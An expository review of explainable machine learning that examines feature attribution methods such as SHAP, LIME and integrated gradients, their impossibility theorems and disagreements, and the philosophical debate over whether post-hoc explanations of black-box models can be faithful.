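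The statistical association property is a proposed requirement that a feature get a non-zero score only if it has a statistical association with the target. Its proponents argue that scores need this property if people are to use them to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new associations or choose what to change in the world. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and counterfactual explanations all lack it. Interpretable models have the same problem, because anyone who reads the formula x₁ − x₂ can wrongly take the weight of −1 to mean that x₂ is associated with the target.

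Testing faithfulness by removing high-scoring features would not reveal the problem either. Removing x₂ makes the model's predictions worse, so x₂'s high score would pass the test.

The score for x₂ correctly describes the model's formula, and it misleads only readers who take it as information about the quantity the model predicts. If someone enters 4 instead of 3 for x₂, the output falls from 1 to 0. But Haufe and colleagues point out that if x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. Similarly, when a cook weighs flour in a bowl and subtracts the bowl's weight, entering the wrong weight for the bowl changes the answer, but using a heavier bowl does not.

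*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates these questions by defining several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and shows when those senses coincide. Three of them are enough to distinguish the suppressor from the lender's duplicate income record, if income helps to predict repayment.

| Question about x₂ | Duplicate income record | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output change if only x₂ changes? | no | yes |
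| Is x₂ by itself associated with the outcome? | yes | no |
| Does x₂ add information about the outcome to someone who has x₁? | no | yes |

The answers are opposite in every row. Interventional scores follow the top row, so the duplicate gets 0 and the suppressor gets −3. The statistical association property concerns the middle row. In its title, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls a suppressor's score a false positive, which assumes that the middle row is the one that matters.

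Under that assumption, features that are informative only in combination can score 0. For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, the position of one switch gives no information about the light. Any explanation with the statistical association property would have to score both switches at 0, although together they determine whether the light is on. Raskutti and colleagues use the same logical function to show that a feature can be uninformative alone and informative in combination. This matters for science because Haufe and colleagues list the discovery of genetic interactions among the purposes that need the property.

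Some methods do give suppressors a score of 0. The Pattern method scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the example above. It would also give 0 to both light switches. Haufe and colleagues report that newer versions of the method for non-linear models have performed better than earlier methods on benchmarks that use artificial data, where researchers decide which features are related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) introduced one of these benchmarks and found that many popular methods did poorly. Real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the target, and Wilming and colleagues concede that the right score is then unclear.

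Suppressors also complicate the search for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to applicants' sex, it may be favouring one sex, or it may be removing an effect of sex from some other measurement. For example, the output of the formula x₁ − x₂ is statistically independent of x₂. If x₂ were a person's sex, the model would satisfy demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires this independence. It would fail a standard that forbids the output to change when only the recorded sex changes, and an employer can't decide which standard to meet from a feature score.

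### Predicting the effect of a change

People who have received a decision, and engineers who are testing a model, often want to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. Kumar and colleagues show with a one-feature model why a Shapley value may not tell them:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

Let x follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and therefore a score of 2. This is the highest output the model can give, so any change to x would lower it, even though the positive score and above-average x make a further increase look promising.

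Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the problem is general. Their theorem applies under these conditions:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the reference.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function, value and reference.
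- **A rich class of models:** the model could be any of a large class, including models that behave in any chosen way near the case and follow straight lines further away. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

The reference must also include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP are complete and linear.

Suppose a user sees only the scores for one case and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near that case. Let p be the user's chance of being right about a rising model, and q the chance of being right about a falling one, each taken for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

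p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. However cleverly the user reads the scores, they cannot guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof builds models that behave differently near the case but have the same score. With a single feature, a case at x = 1 and a reference at 0, completeness forces the score to be f(1) − f(0). What the model does elsewhere makes no difference to the score, as three models show:

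- Model A is f(x) = x. It rises at x = 1 and has a score of 1.
- Model B climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with a slope of −1 and passes through 1 at x = 1. It also has a score of 1.
- Model C drops from 5 at x = 0 to 0.9 at x = 0.9, then rises with a slope of 1. Near x = 1 it is identical to model A, but its score is −4.

A user who sees a score of 1 cannot distinguish model A from model B. If the user answers "rising" with probability p, they are right about A with probability p and about B with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities sum to 1. For a model with many features, we can add up such functions, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps the score it would have alone. If the reference is a whole population instead of a single point, we can change the model far from x until its average output gives the required score.

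The theorem covers two common tasks. In recourse, a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better result. In spurious feature detection, an engineer wants to know whether the output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which is linear but not complete and always gives the correct answer for small enough changes. It also does not apply if the user already knows the model is linear, since the scores then determine the weights. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values but have not proved one.

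A method can fail in the worst case and still work well on typical models, so the researchers also looked at average performance. For a family of simple curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with random a, they proved that the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and tested both tasks on 20 cases per dataset. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular datasets, the gradient, a smoothed version of it, and LIME sometimes did much better.

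The recourse experiment tested SHAP more harshly than necessary, because it treated a high positive score as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output. For a linear model with a positive weight, the score βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ) is negative for anyone below the average, so this reading fails even where the score determines the weight exactly. Using each feature's lowest value as the reference avoids this problem, and integrated gradients generally did better with that reference than with the average. Bilodeau and colleagues chose this reading because published applications use it, so the experiment is good evidence against a common practice but weaker evidence about what a careful expert could infer. On images, every method performed close to chance, but the test was about single pixels, whereas people usually read heat maps by region.

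Bilodeau and colleagues quote a published study of clinical trials that relied on a similar inference. It took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem may not apply directly here, because its proof needs features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that helps in some combinations and harms in others can have an average effect of zero.

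Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach: decide exactly what the question is, then run the model on altered inputs and look. They calculated how many runs this takes for detecting a spurious feature. If the output changes by at most L for each unit of the feature, n runs at random points within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that is not there. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together, and ten pixels of a watermark already need about 20,000 runs. This is affordable for a small model but not for every combination of pixels in a photograph.

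### Logically irrelevant features

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a relevant feature a score of 0 and an irrelevant one a non-zero score in the same case. The paper uses a logical definition of relevance, based on sets of features whose values guarantee the model's output whatever values the other features take. Every feature in such a set must be necessary for the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets, and irrelevant otherwise.

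A shop's delivery fees can illustrate this. Members pay £1 whatever they order. Non-members pay nothing for a large order and £4 for a small one. For a member with a large order, membership alone guarantees the fee of £1, and the size of the order is irrelevant. If all four kinds of customer are equally common, the average fee is £1.50 overall, £1 for members, £0.50 for customers with large orders, and £1 for members with large orders. The Shapley values are

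membership: ½[(1 − 1.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0

order size: ½[(0.5 − 1.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.5

Membership and order size are independent here, so both methods of filling in absent features give the same scores, and the choice of method does not cause the problem. Membership lowers the expected fee by 50p if it is added first and raises it by 50p if it is added second, so 0 is the correct average. But 0 is a bad answer for a customer who asks why they paid £1, because they would have paid nothing without the membership, while a smaller order would have cost them the same.

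*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes-or-no variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that every tool based on these values is fundamentally flawed. It attributes the flaw to the averaging, because some sets of features should not count when assigning importance, whereas any group of players may form in Shapley's original setting. In the delivery example, the misleading 50p comes from comparing the customer with non-members, whose fees follow a different rule.

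These results show that the failure can happen, but not how often. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of the affected functions to future research. The proofs therefore don't show that every tool is flawed, but they do rule out treating a Shapley ranking as a ranking of what determined the output.

Marques-Silva and Huang propose a measure of importance that respects logical relevance. Its advantage is that an explanation comes with a guarantee the customer can check, such as "members always pay £1". But it may take a lot of computing. To confirm by enumeration that 10 out of 30 yes-or-no features guarantee an output, a computer has to run the model on all of the roughly one million combinations of the other 20, and each further free feature doubles that number. Marques-Silva and Huang expect their measure to be efficient for some models, such as decision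 trees, whose structure makes it unnecessary to list every combination.

The guarantee of a logic-based explanation also has to hold for combinations of feature values that never occur. A lender's rule might need an extra condition only to exclude an applicant aged 20 with 30 years of work experience. Logic-based explanations therefore share a weakness with interventional Shapley values, since both depend on how the model behaves on impossible cases.

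### Replies from users

Some people accept most of these criticisms and still use Shapley values. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, whose author has also written a book on SHAP, calls rejecting methods for their flaws "explainability perfectionism". It argues that a method should be judged by whether it does more good than harm across its real uses, so an example in which it misleads is no reason to abandon it. Nobody has a representative sample of those uses. In the author's experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of the same model, but the author admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

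The post also makes a point that bears on the impossibility theorem. In a linear or additive model, a feature's SHAP score is its effect in the case at hand minus its average effect. If a user plots the scores of many cases against the feature's values, the points trace the model's curve for that feature. In the refused-loan example, the bank's formula was min(income, 1) + 0.5 × savings, so the SHAP scores for income would rise until income reached 1 and then stay level. The plot would therefore reveal the cap, which a single applicant's score doesn't show.

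Bilodeau and colleagues considered a user who has the scores for only one case. The models in their proof are additive, so a plot of the scores for enough cases near x would show that model A is rising and model B is falling. An engineer who can run the model thousands of times can therefore learn much more from SHAP than an applicant who receives one list of scores. Plots are less clear when features interact, as in the delivery example, where order size matters for non-members but not for members.

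## What does it mean when two methods disagree?

When two explanations of the same prediction conflict, at least one may be wrong, but both may be correct if they describe different things. An explanation can also change because the model has changed. Critics need to distinguish between these possibilities before they can count disagreement against explanation methods.

### Measuring disagreement

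In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had seen methods disagree. All but one thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. Instead, they compared each method's top five to ten features, checking which appeared, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result.

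The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Let T(A, k) be the k features with the largest scores in explanation A, ignoring signs. Then

feature agreement = |T(A, k) ∩ T(B, k)| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if position and sign both match. The other two measures compare the order of features the user selects. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order, and rank correlation runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones.

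How much two methods appear to disagree depends heavily on the measure. For the refused loan, the gradient ranks savings above income and the Shapley value does the reverse. Feature agreement for the top two is a perfect 1, because there are only two features, but rank agreement is 0 and rank correlation is −1.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works with any model), the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They used tabular data on criminal defendants (seven features) and loan applicants (20 features), as well as news texts and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked features in negatively correlated orders for some defendants.

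On news texts, rank agreement over the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with each other. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001.

Some of these figures overstate the disagreement. Rank agreement treats a word that moves from third place to fourth as a complete mismatch, and the methods agreed more on a measure that gave credit for near misses. Feature agreement overstates how well the methods agree on the defendants' data, where the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Two random sets of five would have an average agreement of 0.71.

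On the tabular data, the gradient method agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient × input. But the gradient method and SmoothGrad both disagreed with the other two, whichever model or measure the researchers used.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, compared explanations of the network trained on data about defendants. Each person saw five pairs of explanations, which the researchers had selected for strong disagreement. When participants saw a conflict, they could choose either explanation or answer that it depended. They chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time.

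Participants most often favoured a method because it had a better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33% of reasons). Other reasons were that an explanation fitted their intuition (32%) and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide, and two used a measure such as faithfulness.

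These numbers are small, but choosing between explanations by intuition is a bad habit even if it is rare. One explanation of the newsgroup classifier showed that it relied on the word "Posting", which no one would have found intuitive. A developer who preferred a more sensible-looking explanation would have discarded the one that revealed the fault.

### One model, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explained much of the pattern. They showed that eight popular attribution methods all fit a simple function g to the black box f near the case x, as LIME does openly. The general formula is

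g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random disturbance that turns x into a nearby input, and its distribution Z defines the neighbourhood. G is the set of simple functions allowed, which are linear for these methods. ℓ measures the error of g at the disturbed input, and E averages this error over the neighbourhood. The weights of the best-fitting g are the feature scores.

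The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in the measure of error:

| Method | Inputs in the neighbourhood | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | slope of f |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise of a chosen size | slope of f |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | x plus noise of a chosen size | output of f |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number just below 1 | slope of f |
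| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | slope of f |
| LIME | x with some features set to 0, giving more weight to copies close to x | output of f |
| KernelSHAP | x with some features set to 0, using weights that produce Shapley values | output of f |
| Occlusion | x with one feature at a time set to 0 | fall in the output of f |

The pairs that agreed most strongly in the earlier experiments are next to each other in this table. SmoothGrad becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks, and integrated gradients becomes gradient × input as the range of multipliers narrows towards 1.

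In the loan example, both explanations fit their own neighbourhoods exactly. The gradient corresponds to the line 1 + 0.5 × savings, which gives the right score for every applicant with an income of at least 1. The Shapley values correspond to 1 point for having the applicant's income and 0.5 for having their savings. That gives the right score for all four combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values of zero.

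Each method gives wrong predictions for the kind of change the other measures. If the applicant's income is removed, extrapolating from the gradient still gives a score of 1.5, but the true score is 0.5. If income rises from 2 to 2.2, spreading the Shapley value evenly over the two units of income predicts a gain of 0.1, but the score stays the same.

Han and colleagues generalised this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any function in G can achieve over all inputs:

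d = min over g in G of [max over all inputs of the error of g]

No function in G has a worst-case error smaller than d. So any explanation g* from G, however well it fits near x, has an error of at least d at the input where its error is largest. If we draw a new neighbourhood along the straight line from x to that input, the explanation has an error of at least d somewhere in it.

Suppose incomes in the loan example range from 0 to 4. Over that range, the straight line with the smallest worst-case error for the income term is 0.25 × income + 0.375, which is never wrong by more than 0.375 points. The gradient's line is exact near our applicant but wrong by a whole point for someone with no income.

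The theorem shows that nobody can name the best method without first specifying a neighbourhood. It doesn't show that explanations fail close to x, because the new neighbourhood in the proof may extend far from x. If the model is linear, d is 0 and the theorem imposes no limit.

The same issue affects tests of faithfulness. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 national statistics, then altered the features that each method had ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, altering these features should barely change the prediction. When the researchers set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The choice of alteration therefore strongly affects which method does best, which is another reason for caution about tests that blur or delete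 parts of an image.

Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the black box exactly if the black box were as simple as g. For continuous data this favours the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, because on a linear model they return the weights, while the other methods return each weight multiplied by the input. The rule is sensible for someone who wants to predict the effect of changing the inputs. But an applicant who wants to know where their points came from needs the weight multiplied by the input, so adopting the rule partly means choosing which question to answer.

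The framework also leaves out several heat map methods, including Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT. Han and colleagues say they exclude Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation because those methods' maps do not depend on the model. That claim is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which Grad-CAM maps changed when researchers scrambled the network's weights.

Another source of disagreement, according to *GRANITE* (2026), is how methods handle interactions and correlations between features. The paper proposes dividing the inputs into regions where these matter less. In the delivery-fee example, order size affects the fee only for non-members. If we explain members and non-members separately, every method can agree that order size makes no difference to members. But the explanation for members then leaves out the comparison with non-members, which a member may want.

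A single method can also give different results when its settings change. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which concerns flood detection from radar images, notes that occlusion scores change with how the software hides parts of an image. Sarpong and Commey argue that a conflict is informative only if the methods share the same reference, way of representing absent features, and kind of disturbance. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. By this standard, a conflict between the gradient and KernelSHAP does not show that either is faulty. If one method gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, that method is unstable.

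A user who receives only a list of scores cannot make these checks. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a local explanation of a complex model gives the user no tangible information unless the developer also states that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable around the case. For instance, the loan applicant would need to know that the gradient of 0 for income holds for any income above 1.

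### Equally accurate models

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) kept the explanation method the same and changed the model. Model indeterminacy means that several models fit the data and the developer's goals about equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

They used three public datasets about missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and drivers' insurance claims. For each, they trained 1,224 models, including logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network, and kept the best 36. They also trained the best design 100 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

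They then calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model in each set. All models used the same reference cases and the same random samples, so any difference in the scores came from the models. The table gives the chance that two models from the same set produce conflicting explanations for the same person.

| | Credit cards | Loans | Car insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best 36 models** | | | |
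| Different top three features or signs | 79.4% | 59.9% | 76.6% |
| A top-five feature changes sign | 54.9% | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| **Same design, different random seed** | | | |
| Different top three features or signs | 51.1% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| A top-five feature changes sign | 9.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% |

The measure of different top features is strict, since swapping one feature for another with nearly the same score counts as a disagreement. A change of sign is more serious, because one model's explanation would list an applicant's existing credit lines as hurting the application and another's would list them as helping. The models' decisions varied less than their explanations. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models disagreed about a person between 4.35% and 12.7% of the time.

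The duplicate income records from the previous section show how this can happen. One model uses only the tax office's record and another uses only the employer's, but they give the same output for every real applicant. Interventional Shapley values give all the credit to the tax record for the first model and to the employer's record for the second. Conditional Shapley values split the credit equally between the two records for both models, so the explanations match.

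Brunet and colleagues analysed this effect for linear models. Suppose a developer accepts any model whose loss, a measure of its average error, is within ε of the best possible. If the features are independent, the weight of feature k can lie anywhere in the range

θₖ* ± √( ε / (mean of xₖ² + α) )

where θₖ* is the best weight and α is a setting that discourages large weights. If the range includes 0, equally acceptable models can give the feature opposite signs. Correlation widens the range. With ε = 0.01, a mean square of 1 and a negligible α, the weight can move by 0.1 in either direction. If the feature has a correlation of 0.95 with another feature of the same variance, it can move by about 0.32.

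A lender can't use agreement on the prediction to tell whether the explanations will agree too. The uncertainty of a person's prediction had almost no correlation with how well the models' explanations agreed on two of the datasets, and a weak to moderate correlation on the loan data. A prediction depends on the value of the model's function at one point, while an explanation also depends on the function's shape around that point.

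Model type seems to matter most. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared models across 24 datasets and found that explanations agreed strongly between models of the same type. They agreed much less between models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, even when the models made the same predictions. This fits the higher rates of conflict that Brunet and colleagues found among the best 36 models, which included different designs.

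The Shapley values may still describe each of these models correctly. As Brunet and colleagues point out, a faithful explanation should change when the model's function changes. But "this model counted your credit lines against you" does not imply "the data show that your credit lines make you a risk". An explanation may also become out of date as soon as the lender retrains the model.

One remedy is to combine several models. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) reports that explanations of combined models agreed with each other more closely, though it treats the problem as unsolved. The lender would also have to use the combined model for its decisions. Otherwise, the explanation would describe a different model from the one that made the decisions.

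### Should trustworthy explanations agree?

Scientists often trust a result more when independent methods reach it. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) applies this idea to explainable AI and proposes two necessary conditions for trusting an explanation.

**Explanatory robustness** is agreement across methods. Let z be a case together with the model's output, and let X and Y be two explanation methods with the same goal. They must satisfy

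d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε

where φ converts one explanation into the form of the other, d measures the distance between them, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The methods must also give different explanations for sufficiently different cases.

**Explanation method robustness** is consistency within a single method. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should usually get different ones. Both conditions also apply when comparing whole models. The heat maps that barely changed when researchers scrambled a network's weights fail the second condition, because very different networks got similar explanations.

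Schuster and Boge require consistency within each method because all the methods may agree with one another and still be wrong. In the table of neighbourhoods, integrated gradients and gradient × input agree largely because of how they work, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. Developers can also control how much explanation methods disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making agreement between the methods part of a model's training objective.

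The refused loan is a good test of the proposal because the formula is known. The gradient and the Shapley value rank income and savings in opposite orders, yet both are correct. Schuster and Boge can reply that they require agreement only between methods with the same explanatory goal, and these two have different goals.

But this reply makes the condition hard to apply. Schuster and Boge give explaining an individual decision as an example of a goal, and the gradient and the Shapley value both do that. If goals are this broad, the condition rules out two correct explanations. If goals are narrow enough that these two methods have different ones, then so do LIME and SHAP, whose frequent disagreement Schuster and Boge count as a reason for distrust. And if two methods must share a neighbourhood and measure of error, they calculate the same quantity, so comparing them can reveal only mistakes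 in the calculation. That is a useful check for methods that estimate scores from samples, but it is much weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

The gradient also fails the condition of consistency within a method, even though it is correct in every case. Its score for income changes abruptly at the cap, and an applicant with income 2 and savings 3, who scores 2.5 and gets the loan, has the same gradient as the refused applicant. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions where cases should get the same explanation, but a user of a real black box would not know where to make them.

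Inconsistency is therefore a reason to investigate an explanation, but it doesn't show that the explanation is false. However, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, point out that faithful explanations can contradict each other, and that an organisation can exploit this by choosing the one that suits it. The bank could show the refused applicant the Shapley values, which make income look like their main strength, and leave out the gradient, which would show that earning more won't help.

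## Must a simple explanation of a complex model be false?

When a heat map hardly reacts to a network's weights, the fault lies in one method, and a better method might not share it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the more general objection that any simple explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, whichever method produced it.

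### Rudin's argument

1. A post-hoc explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the black box.
2. If the imitation matched the black box everywhere, people could use it instead and would not need the black box.
3. So if people do need the black box, the imitation must differ from it somewhere.
4. Users can't tell where the two differ, so they can't know whether a particular explanation is right.
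5. An explanation they can't trust gives them no reason to trust the black box.
6. For high-stakes decisions, developers can usually build an interpretable model that is just as accurate, and they should use that.

Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nothing shows which cases those are.

A simpler imitation of a model must differ from it somewhere, but that difference may be far from the case a person is asking about. In the refused loan example, the gradient gives a straight line that is wrong for applicants with incomes below the cap but exactly right for the applicant who asked.

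Many explanations also don't imitate the model. The counterfactual explanation "One more unit of savings would have got you the loan" is simpler than the bank's formula because it leaves things out, but everything in it is true. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to counterfactual explanations, though she has other objections to them, for instance that the smallest change may differ from person to person.

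Her more damaging point is that an imitation can match the original model's outputs but calculate them differently. COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one input, and claimed that the scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a rule such as "high risk because he is black" could reproduce the scores fairly well and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

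Changing only the recorded race and running the black box again would expose this error, but that requires access to the black box. Measuring how often the two models agree would not reveal it.

An explanation can also be true but useless. Rudin shows two nearly identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Each may correctly show which pixels affected the score, but neither shows how the network used those pixels.

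### Unfaithful by definition

Afroogh and colleagues make the objection part of their definition of explainable AI. They argue that if a second model were clearly faithful to the black box, the black box would instead count as an interpretable model and would not need XAI. They conclude that the second model in XAI is "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown".

Afroogh and colleagues' definition of a black box assumes what Rudin tried to prove. Suppose a bank keeps its loan formula secret, and an outsider works out the exact formula by submitting thousands of invented applications. The outsider has correctly explained a black box after the fact. Under the definition, though, this success doesn't count, because the model stopped being a black box once the outsider succeeded. The definition excludes every successful explanation, so it can't be used to measure how often explanations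 fail.

The definition also affects their practical advice. They consider having experts check explanations before users see them, but say this would only produce misinformation with an expert's approval. This assumes that the explanations are misinformation, which is what the experts would be checking.

Afroogh and colleagues also offer a formal version, which they compare to Russell's paradox in set theory. If the second model is complete and faithful, it makes itself unnecessary. If it isn't, a third model has to explain how the second relates to the first, a fourth has to explain the third, and so on endlessly. Neither outcome is a contradiction. A translation succeeds if it lets someone do without the original. And people can check how well two models agree without a third, by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results.

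The more plausible claim behind the formalism, which Afroogh and colleagues call the deep-superficial paradox, is that a full account of a large network is too complicated to follow, while an account people can follow leaves out or distorts most of what the network does. This is probably true of accounts of a whole network, but less clearly true of an answer to one narrow question about it.

### Rationalisation or idealisation

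Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, discusses the charge that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations, like the reasons people invent to justify choices they made on other grounds. He states the charge with three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the black box, it doesn't match the black box's outputs perfectly, and an explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because scientific models have the same faults and people learn from them.

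One of his examples is the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R a constant. The theory behind it treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, and the van der Waals equation, which corrects for the attraction, is more accurate. But a student who learns the simpler law does understand gases better than before.

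Another example departs further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed give blood to bats that have not. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists model it as a repeated game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces without sex. They make these false assumptions on purpose, to isolate the long-run benefit of returning favours from other influences.

Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations. Fleisher lists three signs of an idealisation: it makes the model simple enough to follow, gives unimportant factors an obviously false value to show that they don't matter, and leaves out some real influences to isolate the one of interest. He finds all three in LIME, which fits a straight line, greys out the parts of a picture that made little difference, and ignores large changes to the input.

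A dishonest explanation could show the same signs. A bank that wanted to hide its use of applicants' neighbourhoods could issue a simple model that sets the influence of neighbourhood to zero. The second sign also depends on the audience. A physicist knows that molecules attract one another, so they recognise a model that sets this attraction to zero as a simplification. A loan applicant who sees a zero next to "income" can't tell whether the original model ignores income or the explanation leaves it out for simplicity.

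Fleisher treats the signs only as supporting evidence. The model must also predict accurately and capture causal patterns, by which he means how the output changes when one input changes and the rest stay fixed. This gives a usable test, which the explanation of COMPAS by race would fail if race is not an input.

Physicists also know where the gas law stops working. LIME gives no such limits for its income slope of 0.16, from the wide window. That slope is wrong for every applicant, since the true slope is 1 below the cap and 0 above it. To be a useful idealisation, it would need a statement of which incomes it covers and how large its errors are.

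Fleisher concedes that many current uses of XAI may lack this kind of support, because methods often disagree and some are easy to manipulate. He shows that a simplified explanation can give understanding, but not how often one does.

### Giving up on true explanations

Páez concedes more to the critics in *Axe the X in XAI*. He argues that philosophers' accounts of scientific explanation don't fit neural networks. In one classic account, for example, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws, but a description of a trained network is a long list of particular weights and contains no such laws. He would drop the word "explanation" and the requirement that explanations be true, and aim for understanding instead.

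Páez holds that people understand a model if they can use what they know about it, for instance to predict what it would do in a different case, repair it, or get a different result from it. For such purposes, a simplified model only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Researchers can test for this kind of understanding by giving people new cases. Páez doubts that single counterfactuals or feature scores would do well, because they show what made a difference but not how the features work together. He prefers simplified models of the whole system, such as short decision trees.

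On Páez's account, a simplification is useful rather than misleading if it correctly answers its users' what-if questions, even if it is wrong about the model's internal steps. This standard requires more truth than he suggests, because someone who correctly works out what a model would do in a different case has learned something true about it. Páez points out that many counterfactual claims are impossible to verify. That is fair for the climate, since nobody can rerun the last century with less carbon dioxide, but anyone with access to an AI model can change an input and run it again.

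Páez's main example is a set of short rule lists for predicting strokes, which were about as accurate as one standard black-box method. But these lists are interpretable models that Rudin and other researchers trained directly on patient data, not imitations of another model.

### Explanations as scientific hypotheses

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) draws on scientific practice to answer Rudin. Even an interpretable model simplifies the world it describes. If we accept that, Oh argues, we should also accept an explanation that simplifies a model, provided its limits are stated and it leads to predictions researchers can test.

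The supporting case is a study of type 2 diabetes in which researchers trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue, then used several explanation methods to see what the networks relied on. The results led them to suspect that fat cells lie closer to the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin, in people with the disease than in people without it. They then measured the distances and found that the difference held up in statistical tests that allowed for age, sex and body mass index.

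The measurement is valid whether or not the explanations were faithful to the networks. A misleading explanation would only have wasted a test, so these researchers did not need to know whether an explanation was true before acting on it.

A refused loan applicant has no such safeguard. They want to know how this decision was made, and for that purpose the two kinds of simplification are not equivalent. An interpretable model may predict wrongly who will repay a loan, but it still shows exactly how it reached its decision. Oh limits the defence to scientific discovery and admits that no measurable criteria exist yet for how far an explanation may depart from the truth.

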